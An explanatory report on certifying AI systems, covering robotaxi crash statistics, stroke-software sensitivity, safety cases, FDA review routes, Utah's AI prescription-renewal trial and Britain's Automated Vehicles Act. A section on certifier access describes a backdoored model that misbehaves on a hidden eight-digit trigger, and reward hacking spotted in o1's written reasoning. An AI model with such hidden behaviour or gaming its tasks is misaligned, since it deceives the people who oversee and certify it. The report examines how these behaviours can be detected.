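Other operators have published much less. IIHS says that companies other than Waymo do not volunteer their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across all operators, which requires no mileage data but does not measure crash rates. In July Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 7.9 incidents per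 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so even if "notable" includes every injury, Tesla's record cannot rule out an injury crash rate twice as high as theirs. Tesla can quickly reduce this uncertainty by driving more miles. It drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, though Waymo still drove seven times as far nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

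Waymo accumulated its miles by running the service, so nobody could have used them to decide whether to start it. The miles also come from many software versions, which Waymo pools because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the service's effect so far, but the 3/n rule requires the same system in every trial, and a certifier usually has to judge the newest version.

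### Ninety cases out of a hundred

Diagnostic tools fail often enough for a tester to count the failures, but a small test leaves a lot of doubt about the true failure rate. If a tool finds 90 of 100 strokes in a test, its sensitivity, s, the share it would find among all patients like these, need not be 90%. In samples of 100 strokes, the number found will average 100 · s, with a standard deviation of √(100 · s · (1 − s)), and about 95% of samples will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of that average. The 95% confidence interval contains every value of s for which 90 falls within that range.

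If the tool's true sensitivity were 82.6%, it would find an average of 82.6 strokes in 100, with a standard deviation of 3.8, and a result of 90 would be just inside the expected range. The same is true at 94.5%, where the standard deviation is 2.3. The interval therefore runs from about 83% to 94%, so a hospital that buys this tool may get one that misses as few as six strokes in 100 or as many as 17.

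Only patients who had a stroke help narrow the confidence interval for sensitivity. Estimating sensitivity to within two percentage points takes about 860 of them, which means collecting 8,600 scans if one in ten shows a stroke. Ha and colleagues had 176 patients but only 53 blockages, so each program's 83% sensitivity has an interval from about 71% to 91%.

### Why another hospital gets different results

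A confidence interval accounts for chance in drawing the sample, but not for differences between the patients in the test and those at another hospital. If a program catches 95% of clots in the large arteries and 70% in the smaller ones, its sensitivity will be 90% at a hospital where four-fifths of the clots are in large arteries, but 80% at one where only two-fifths are. The second figure is below the first hospital's entire confidence interval. Differences like this may explain part of the range from 52% to 98% that Susanti and colleagues found across studies.

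Alerts can also become less reliable even when the program's accuracy stays the same. Suppose it catches 90% of strokes and raises a false alarm on 5% of scans without a stroke. At a hospital where 30% of scans show a stroke, 89% of its alerts are correct. At one where 5% of scans do, only 49% of alerts are correct, and the staff may start ignoring them. Scanners and the timing of the dye also vary between hospitals, and nobody can calculate their effect without testing the program on local scans.

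McDermid and colleagues make a similar point about physical machines. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it uses around frail people who move unpredictably. In a factory, the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. A safety certificate for the robot would be almost meaningless unless it specified where the robot would be used.

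### Inside a safety case

Nobody certifies a car or a robot on its test record alone. In an engineers' mailing-list thread called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem objected that they had ignored everything about a car except its accident-free miles. Any developer would take many precautions, so the better question is how much those miles add to the confidence that the precautions already justify.

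Sound initial confidence in a car's safety can greatly reduce the number of test miles needed. Suppose engineers have good reason to be 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, but see a 10% chance that it is double the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance that it is double falls to about 1.4%. If they had started at 50–50, the same miles would leave an 11% chance. A developer usually sets out the reasons for its initial confidence in a safety case.

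A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products such as self-driving vehicles, requires one but sets no pass mark for performance, so the developer has to argue that its own targets are good enough. Before Waymo releases a new configuration of its system, it prepares a safety case arguing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It breaks down the possible hazards and tests the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the surrounding operations against acceptance criteria.

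For example, in one study that Waymo cites, researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced a driver with their software.

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The software would prevent most fatal crashes |
| Argument | If it avoids crashes that killed people when humans drove, it will avoid similar ones on the road |
| Evidence | In simulation it avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond |
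| Possible rebuttals | The simulation may be kinder than a real street; other cities may have different crashes; the sample contains only crashes that humans had |

The last rebuttal seems the most serious. A collection of human crashes cannot include those that only software would cause, such as a crash caused by braking hard for a shadow on a fast road, so a car could avoid every crash in the collection and still crash in new ways. Waymo's road data resolve much of this problem because they include every kind of crash its cars are involved in, but the company could not have had those data before its first release.

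Safety cases can also understate the chance that two safeguards will fail together. If a hazard gets through only when both fail, and each fails once in 1,000 times, the developer may multiply the rates and claim that both will fail once in a million times. That holds only if the failures are independent. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from something that disables both, such as low sun blinding two cameras, both will fail about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times more often than the developer claims. McDermid and colleagues call these common cause failures. The two stroke programs that Ha and colleagues tested each missed nine of 53 blockages. Independent programs would have shared one or two misses, but these shared six. A hospital that used the second program as a backup for the first would have missed 11% of blockages, not the 3% expected if the misses were independent.

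Sometimes nobody seriously looks for rebuttals to a safety case. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for 30 years, and that the independent adviser had supported the work without properly reading it.

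General-purpose AI models fit this method badly because they have no single stated use. Even a car part is hard to analyse apart from its use. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an electric motor that might drive one wheel or a whole axle, and say that covering all the possibilities is more complex than analysing one actual design. A language model has far more uses. Developers instead mostly test these models for dangerous capabilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. These tests can show that a model is able to do harm, but estimating how likely the harm is requires knowing who will use the model and for what.

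### How much the certifier can see

A certifier can only raise rebuttals about things it can check. At a minimum, a developer can let the certifier send queries to the model and read its answers. The developer can also give access to the model's internals, meaning the numerical weights and the calculations that turn an input into an output, or to the records of how it trained and tested the model.

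| Access | What the certifier can check | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the system responds to inputs the certifier thinks of trying | Failures that need an unusual input; whether customers get the same version |
| Internals | Which small changes to an input push the system towards failure; how it behaves without its safeguards | Whether the developer trained the model on the test questions |
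| Training and development records | What the training data contained or left out; which earlier tests failed | Anything the developer did not record |

Test queries can prove little about a widely used system. By the 3/n rule, if a certifier sends 10,000 queries and gets no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day would give 300 dangerous answers a day. Even this bound holds only if the certifier's queries are a random sample of what users will ask, and users who want dangerous answers choose their queries to get them.

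Deliberate tampering is even harder to find. If an employee has trained a model to misbehave whenever a request contains a particular eight-digit number, a certifier guessing numbers would need about 50 million attempts on average. A certifier with access to the model's internals can search more efficiently by calculating which changes to the input matter, but might still not find the number. The certifier might find it immediately in the training records if the employee left the examples there.

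Partial access also helps. McDermid and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of o1, a 2024 model that wrote out its reasoning before it answered. Testers who used that reasoning found cases of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. An outsider who saw only the final answers might have counted some of these cases as successes.

Developers have a legitimate reason to restrict access, since anyone who stole the weights could run the model without its safeguards. Letting the certifier work on the developer's own computers reduces that risk. How much access the certifier needs also depends on the claim. Queries may be enough to certify that a stroke program reaches a stated sensitivity on a stated kind of patient, if the certifier supplies scans the developer has never seen. Queries cannot prove that a model contains no hidden behaviour, and neither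 can full access to today's models.

### What people think the certificate covers

A certificate usually concerns one version of a product, tested for one use against one standard, but people who see it tend to conclude that the product is safe. Accountants call a similar problem the "expectation gap". Investors often take a clean audit to mean that a company is healthy, when the auditor has only judged whether its accounts give a fair picture. Professionals make this mistake too. The FDA had to remind hospitals what its permission for stroke software covered, although hospitals are much better placed than patients to know.

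Waymo's published safety evidence has limits that a passenger could easily miss. The company says its crash statistics do not establish whether its cars are "safe enough", a question it leaves to its safety case. The crash comparison excludes motorways and covers only cities that get little snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Waymo also mentions an independent audit which found that its remote assistance programme follows industry best practice. The audit covered the staff and procedures that help a car in ambiguous situations, but a hurried reader could mistake it for an assessment of the driving.

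A lower overall death rate can hide a higher risk for some people. Another message in the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* thread warns that safety involves more than net failure rates, and mentions the transfer of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and robotaxis would kill 20 and 30. A certificate that considered only the total would be accurate in saying that deaths would halve, but pedestrians would have good reason to feel deceived. Waymo's figures instead show 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, which anyone can check because the company breaks its results down by type of crash.

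A law that requires an audit can leave a gap between what the auditor measures and what the public assumes was checked. A 2021 New York City law made audits of AI hiring tools mandatory. According to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy group, the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. CDT warns that badly designed assessment can overlook the most important risks and end up protecting AI companies more than the public. A job applicant who hears that a tool passed its audit will probably assume that somebody checked whether it treats people like her fairly, even if the auditor measured something else.

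*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) proposes that certifiers disclose their testing methods and standards in aggregate and issue a compact certificate or score for each client. The disclosure would let specialists see which conditions a certifier never tests, such as small arteries or snow. The score is riskier because people easily mistake a single number for a guarantee. It would mislead fewer people if the certifier had to print the approved use and the tested conditions beside it in type of the same size.

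## Approval of medical AI by a public authority

The FDA has authorised AI products for the American market since 1995. It authorised ten AI-enabled devices in the first ten years and 253 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. Its public list, which the agency warns is incomplete, had 1,614 entries by 5 September 2026. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, sorted the entries by each device's route to market.

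| Route | What the FDA decides | AI devices | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Whether the device is equivalent to one already on the market | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo classification | Whether rules written for a new type of device can control its risks | 40 | 2.5% |
| Premarket approval | Whether the device's own evidence shows that it is safe and effective | 21 | 1.3% |

Each route's share of the list has hardly changed. FDA Law Blog counted 1,247 devices on an earlier version, and 358 of the 367 added since then came through the 510(k) route.

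### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most class I devices, such as bandages, need no review. Most AI devices fall into class II. Class III contains devices that keep people alive or could seriously hurt them.

A 510(k), named after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is a notice that a developer sends the FDA at least 90 days before it plans to sell a device. The developer picks a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market, and submits a comparison with it, along with the proposed instructions, software documentation and test results. For imaging software, those results often come from running the program on stored scans. The FDA does not reassess the predicate. It clears the new device if it finds the two "substantially equivalent", which means that they have the same intended use, any difference in technology raises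 no new kinds of safety question, and the new device is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

The law automatically puts a new type of device in class III because it has no predicate. The developer can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to move it to class I or II. The developer describes the risks, proposes ways to control them and submits evidence, which often includes a clinical study. The FDA decides whether the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks and whether the controls are sufficient. If it grants the request, it creates a new device type with its own "special controls", and later products can use the device as a predicate. Viz.AI Contact, the first stroke triage program, went through De Novo in 2018, so later stroke triage programs can take the 510(k) route.

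Premarket approval is for class III devices. The developer submits full reports of its clinical studies and details of how it makes the device. The FDA judges the device on evidence about the device itself, and may inspect the factory and consult outside experts. Under the Supreme Court's decisions in *Riegel* and *Lohr*, courts treat approved and cleared devices differently when patients sue.

### What "intended use" leaves to the clinician

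All three routes depend on the intended use, the purpose for which the developer offers the product. The FDA infers it from the instructions, the advertising and anything else the developer claims. Intended use also determines whether software is a medical device. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that the legal definition covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A developer can therefore bring a product under FDA review by changing only its marketing.

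The FDA judges whether a device works well enough for its stated purpose in the stated group of patients. The clinician decides whether her patient belongs to that group, whether to believe the output and what to do about it. Congress has barred the FDA from interfering with the practice of medicine, so she may also use the device for other purposes, relying on her own judgement instead of the agency's.

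A radiologist must read every scan when using the stroke software, so much of the judgment stays with the clinician. Clinicians have much less to judge when they use an autonomous device.

### IDx-DR

In April 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, the first AI system it authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina that can cause blindness if it is not found in time. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in a year. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and one model of camera.

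Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the developer, published the trial with colleagues that year. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The staff who took the photographs had no experience imaging eyes and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and an independent reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the software's results.

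The software and the reading centre both produced a result for 819 patients. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. (The published paper gives 87.2% and 90.7%, after adjusting for the trial's extra high-risk patients.) Both figures exceeded their targets, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, but the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 82% to 91%, so the true sensitivity could be below the target. The software would have referred 238 patients, 65 of whom did not have the condition, and sent 581 home for a year, 25 of whom did.

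The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepted liability for the system's performance and took out malpractice insurance. This makes sense because a family doctor who orders the test usually lacks the skill to check the result. In 2019 the AMA adopted the same principle as policy, saying that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for misdiagnosis and insure themselves against it. Digital Diagnostics' commitment applies when clinics use the system according to its instructions. A clinic remains responsible if it tests a patient who already has a diagnosis or ignores a referral.

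It is less clear what the developer owes the 25 patients whose disease the system missed. Accepting liability could mean paying only when the system performs worse than it did in the trial, which would do little for a patient whose disease it missed. It could also mean paying for every miss, which is more than the law requires of doctors.

The authorisation of IDx-DR created a new device type, and competitors then gained clearance through the 510(k) route, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. American clinics have had a billing code for this kind of test since 2021. IDx-DR is still sold, now as LumineticsCore.

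### Is the evidence for clearance too thin?

RAPS (2025), the news service of a society for regulatory professionals, reported a study by Siontis and colleagues of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. For almost a quarter of the devices, the developer stated that it had run no clinical performance study. Just over half had a reported study, but only 8% of those studies were prospective (they followed patients forward in time) and 2% were randomised. The researchers relied on public documents, and FDA reviewers see more than the public does.

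Performance can also decline unnoticed along a chain of predicates. If reviewers treat a program as equivalent when its sensitivity is within two percentage points of its predicate's, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 80% over five generations, even though every comparison was sound. The predicate may also not be very similar to the new device. About a third of the machine-learning devices that the FDA cleared in 2024 had a predicate without machine learning.

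AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices* quotes the FDA's defence that each listed device has had "a focused review" of its overall safety and effectiveness, including whether its studies covered a suitable range of patients. There are good reasons to keep the review focused. A program that measures heart chambers as accurately as its predecessor does not need a new trial to prove that the measurements are useful. Stored scans can also be better than a small prospective trial for estimating sensitivity, because a developer can easily collect scans of hundreds of strokes. Reviewing every device as a new type would also delay each product by about seven months, since the median wait for an AI device in 2024 was 151 days for clearance and 372 for a De Novo decision.

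Tests on stored scans cannot show what happens when a nurse takes a blurred photograph or a radiologist learns to ignore the alerts. The IDx-DR trial tested the first problem, and the software could not grade about 4% of the patients. The FDA then required clinical testing under the expected conditions of use in its special controls for the new device type. The maker of EyeArt had to run its own trial in patients, even though it took the 510(k) route.

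So a 510(k) clearance can rest on good evidence if the FDA demands that evidence when it first creates the device type. The criticism applies best to types for which the FDA demanded too little evidence, especially those whose benefit depends on how staff respond to the device. The FDA moved in the wrong direction in January 2026, when it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software (reported by the law firm Sheppard Mullin in *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, 2026).

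### Software the FDA does not review

Some software reaches clinicians without any of this. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four criteria, which the agency reinterpreted in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026):

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
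- It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

Stroke software fails the first test because it analyses scans. A program that reads a patient's record, suggests antibiotics, and shows the guideline and laboratory results behind its suggestion could pass all four. The previous guidance, from 2022, generally required such a program to offer several options. The FDA now says it will not enforce its requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software for patients and caregivers generally remains a device, according to the CITI Program, a research training provider.

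The fourth criterion is the weakest because it requires only that the clinician be able to check the recommendation, and a busy clinician often won't. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, takes its title from this tendency to defer to machines. Language models add another problem, since the reasons they write down may not be the ones that produced their answers. If the recommendation harms a patient, the clinician is the only person the law expected to check it.

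The FDA also leaves low-risk wellness products alone. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) describes the new version of this policy, issued the same day. A wristband that estimates blood pressure can now qualify if it is sold for fitness use, but needs review if it is sold for diagnosing high blood pressure. The agency issued both documents without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call this unusual for such substantial changes and note that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented them as promoting AI innovation.

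The FDA has not settled how to review generative AI. It has cleared at least one triage product built on a general-purpose foundation model, which IntuitionLabs lists as a 2026 landmark. In an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asked how it should assess the risks of generative devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) describes a scheme with two axes: how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The Chamber, a business federation, supports the idea but wants it refined.

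The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Groups representing doctors and hospitals asked it to hold developers responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, since the states regulate the practice of medicine.

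### Licensing software like a doctor

A state could license software that does a doctor's job much as it licenses doctors. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) developed a plan for this with Ateev Mehrotra in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*. According to Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?*, the software would first pass tests of defined skills and then work under supervision at accredited health systems, like a new doctor in residency. Its licence would list what it may do, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow. The software would retake its tests every year, and a board could put it on probation or revoke its licence.

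The proposed rule assigns liability according to the degree of supervision. The supervising clinician and her institution would be liable for high-risk tasks and for software with a restricted licence, and the developer would be liable for lower-risk tasks that the software does alone. This is fair if the clinician can check the work, but if she has 30 seconds for each case, the rule makes her the liability sink for the most dangerous tasks.

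The comparison with doctors has other limits. Passing an exam is weaker evidence of competence for software than for a person, because software can answer hard questions and fail at easy ones. Every copy of a faulty model also makes the same mistake, whereas a bad doctor harms only her own patients. A board might hesitate to suspend the model, because that would remove it from every clinic at once. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial in the same journal, treats the proposal as a clever thought experiment but says someone would still have to define who is responsible.

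PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* describes bills in Idaho and Iowa to license autonomous AI providers. Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a think tank's template for state laws, would license the company that runs the software and require it to carry the equivalent of malpractice insurance. During a two-year trial period, the bill would also cap damages for pain and suffering and give a safe harbour to companies in substantial compliance. Patients would therefore bear part of the losses from mistakes made during the trial, when the evidence is weakest.

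### Utah's prescription trial

Utah has gone furthest in practice. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI there to process prescription renewals for about 190 common drugs, none of them controlled substances. The patient proves her identity, photographs the label and answers questions about side effects, other drugs and her condition. The software checks a national pharmacy database, then either recommends renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

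Utah waived some of its rules for a year under a law for AI experiments, rather than licensing Doctronic's software. The parties signed the contract in October 2025, but it was published as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It requires a doctor to review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% each month. However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic has described sampling only 10% of cases in the second phase.

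In August the trial was still in its first phase. The same article reports that over the first five months the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctor agreed 91% of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. At those rates, the software would recommend about 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, including about 22 that neither doctor would find appropriate. Doctors considered 31% of the software's refusals too cautious.

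Doctronic's own doctors supplied these figures, and the state has ordered an independent evaluation. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that doctors agree with the software as often as they agree with each other, so the 9% of cases where they disagree with it are not all errors. In a second trial, of psychiatric prescriptions, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests, whereas Doctronic's contract lists agreement among the things to measure but sets no minimum. Even if none of 250 patients suffered a serious injury, the true rate could still be 1.2% by the 3/n rule.

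The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months into the Doctronic trial, records no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. The medical board still wanted the trial stopped. Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share its results with the board, but the board's head says he and his colleagues learned of the programme from the news, according to Perrone (2026) in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* The trial has continued, and by October four companies were taking part in Utah's medical AI experiments, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*.

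The state cannot waive federal law, and the software appears to meet the FDA's own criteria for a device, since it deals directly with patients. Doctronic's executives regard the software as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

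Under the contract, anyone injured by a renewal can still sue Doctronic for any remedy available under existing law. Doctronic must cover claims against the AI office and the licensing division. The division promises not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescribers on renewals that the software authorised, but this does not protect them from lawsuits. The state also writes that the agreement "does not constitute an endorsement or approval", although Doctronic could not have started without it.

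The contract requires Doctronic to have sufficient "financial resources" but does not specify an amount or mention malpractice insurance. Fortune (2026) reported that the company says it has a policy that covers the AI and holds it to the same legal standard as a doctor. An insurer can agree to pay claims, but only a court or legislature can decide which standard applies. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled whether the company is liable for mistakes as a prescribing doctor would be, mostly because nobody has asked them to. The slides for the medical board list changes to the trial's terms "to clarify liability", which suggests that the original terms left liability unclear.

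## Authorising automated vehicles and naming who answers for them

Britain has tried to settle in advance who is responsible for self-driving cars. Utah, by contrast, let software renew prescriptions before anyone had settled whether the company behind it would be liable as a prescribing doctor is. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every vehicle the government approves to drive itself must have a named company that is responsible for how it drives. The same approval protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the car's mistakes. Most of the scheme is not yet in force, so nobody knows how well it will work.

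### The self-driving test

A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and it can do so safely and legally using that feature. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. A vehicle that needs a driver to keep watch therefore fails, however well it drives. The transport secretary judges safety and legality for particular places and conditions, which the authorisation must list, so a car could pass for motorways in daylight but fail for city streets.

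The Act defines "safely" only as "to an acceptably safe standard". A statement of safety principles will supply the details, and both Houses of Parliament must approve it before the government can authorise any vehicle. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that Britain's roads are safer than they would be without them. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second. If robotaxis crash 20% less often per mile than the cars they replace, but cheap rides raise total mileage by 30%, there will be 4% more crashes.

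In June, the Department for Transport published a draft statement in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The statement keeps the careful and competent driver as its standard, which the department argues is already higher than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier consultation wanted a higher standard, but industry replied that nobody had defined one that could be measured.

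The department also wants to judge vehicles by their behaviour, such as how they anticipate hazards and treat other road users, and it expects a fleet that behaves like careful drivers to be as safe as they are. The RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, is considering a similar approach to automated lane-keeping. Its benchmark would be more concrete, a person who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

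A test drive, like the exams proposed for medical software, is weaker evidence about software than about a person. But a regulator can observe how a vehicle behaves before launch, whereas collecting enough crash statistics would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The Act also requires the transport secretary to report every year on how authorised vehicles perform, which should reveal some of what the test missed.

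### One company for the car and one for the journey

Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", whose name goes on a public register. It will usually be the developer or the car manufacturer. It has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test, and it must be competent, of good repute and of good financial standing. If the cameras come from one supplier and the maps from another, the regulator has a single company to pursue, and that company still has to sort out Thompson's problem of many hands. The government can also make the company nominate an individual, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information the company supplies.

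The financial requirement could also keep out Shavell's judgment-proof firms, if the government sets the bar high enough.

For vehicles that will not need anyone on board who can drive, the Act adds a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems during the journey, such as a stalled taxi blocking an ambulance. The operator is the deployer, though one company could hold both roles. It will be a crime to use a vehicle with nobody in a position to drive it and no licensed operator overseeing it, with a separate offence if the vehicle kills or seriously injures someone.

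The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle no longer passes the test or has breached a requirement, or after a single traffic infraction. Under the Act, an infraction is anything that would have been an offence if a person had been in control and nothing could be proved about that person's state of mind, so the regulator does not have to decide whether software was reckless.

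These provisions impose duties on the company but do not automatically make it liable to pay compensation. The law firm CMS explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* that ministers will be able to order redress if the company breaches a requirement and road users suffer loss, or even "inconvenience" or "annoyance". Compensation for serious injuries will come mainly from an insurer.

### What the person in the driving seat still answers for

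A "user-in-charge" is someone who sits where she could control an authorised vehicle but is not controlling it, because its self-driving feature is on. She commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives, so she cannot be prosecuted if it runs a red light while she is not watching the road. In other respects the law still treats her as the driver, so she must be sober and hold a licence.

The government must set requirements to ensure that she will notice when the car signals her to take over and have enough time to prepare, and that the car will drive safely in the meantime and cope safely if she does not respond. Her immunity ends when that time runs out, but if she has fallen asleep and the car hits a barrier instead of coping safely, she keeps her immunity because the car breached its own requirements. If she wakes and grabs the wheel a second before a crash that the car has already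 made unavoidable, she is protected as long as she then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

A user-in-charge loses protection if she tampers with the equipment so that the feature works outside its authorised area. She also remains answerable for unpaid tolls and for a badly parked car that she chose to leave. In court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time.

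This is a better position than the stroke radiologist's, but how much better depends on the handover time, which the Act does not set. Someone who has been reading for an hour may need far longer than a few seconds to understand a junction, and if the government sets too short a time, she will become a liability sink again.

### The insurer pays first

An older law, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, governs compensation. If an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone injured, including the person in the driving seat. The victim does not have to show that the software was defective or that anyone was careless. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes in *The road ahead* that ordinary motor insurance covers the driver's fault, but when a vehicle drives itself, the fault is more likely to lie with the vehicle. Without the 2018 Act, many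 victims would have to sue a manufacturer.

The insurer does not always pay in full. A victim who was partly to blame gets less, as in any other accident. The person in charge gets nothing from the insurer if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. A policy can also exclude an insured person's own injuries if she made prohibited changes to the software or skipped an update that she should have known was critical to safety. In that case, the insurer still pays an injured pedestrian but can recover the money from the insured person.

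Once the insurer has paid the victim, it can claim from anyone who would have been liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer of a defective car. The insurer takes over the difficult lawsuit, and it has engineers, lawyers and other claims about the same model to compare. But it recovers money only if its claim succeeds. If insurers prove the developer's liability in only half the cases where the software was at fault, the developer pays for half the harm it causes, and car owners cover the rest through their premiums. The developer is then in the same position as the firm in the earlier example that refused to buy a worthwhile precaution. Insurers can correct some of this by charging more for models that crash more often, which would reduce the developer's sales.

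### How much of the British scheme is in force

The insurer's duty under the 2018 Act has been law since 2021, but it applies only to vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The 2024 Act's authorisation system, which includes self-driving entities, licensed operators and immunity, has not started. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims for 2027. BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' trade body, reports that the safety principles will go to Parliament that year.

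One important part did start on 15 May 2026, and the government can now grant permits for automated passenger services, which exempt their holders from taxi and bus licensing law. The government needs the local licensing authority's consent to permit a taxi-like service, but an authority that does not answer within six weeks is treated as having agreed. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee argues that London's transport authority should issue the permits itself. It also doubts that safety results from American cities would apply to London's streets.

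Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September, under an ordinary private hire licence rather than the new permit, as Popa (2026) describes in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*. At the time, no operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process. The private hire licence requires a human driver who stays ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the whole journey, including any collision, even while software drives. Once the government authorises the software, that responsibility could shift to a company.

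### Type approval and the Dutch decision on Tesla

Before a car can drive itself on British roads, it will also need type approval, the system that most of the world outside North America uses for new vehicles. The manufacturer submits a design to a national authority, which tests it against technical regulations and approves every vehicle built to that design. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply a regulation accept one another's approvals under it, so a manufacturer can go to one authority and sell in dozens of countries. This avoids much repeated testing, but a careless authority can let bad vehicles onto other countries' roads.

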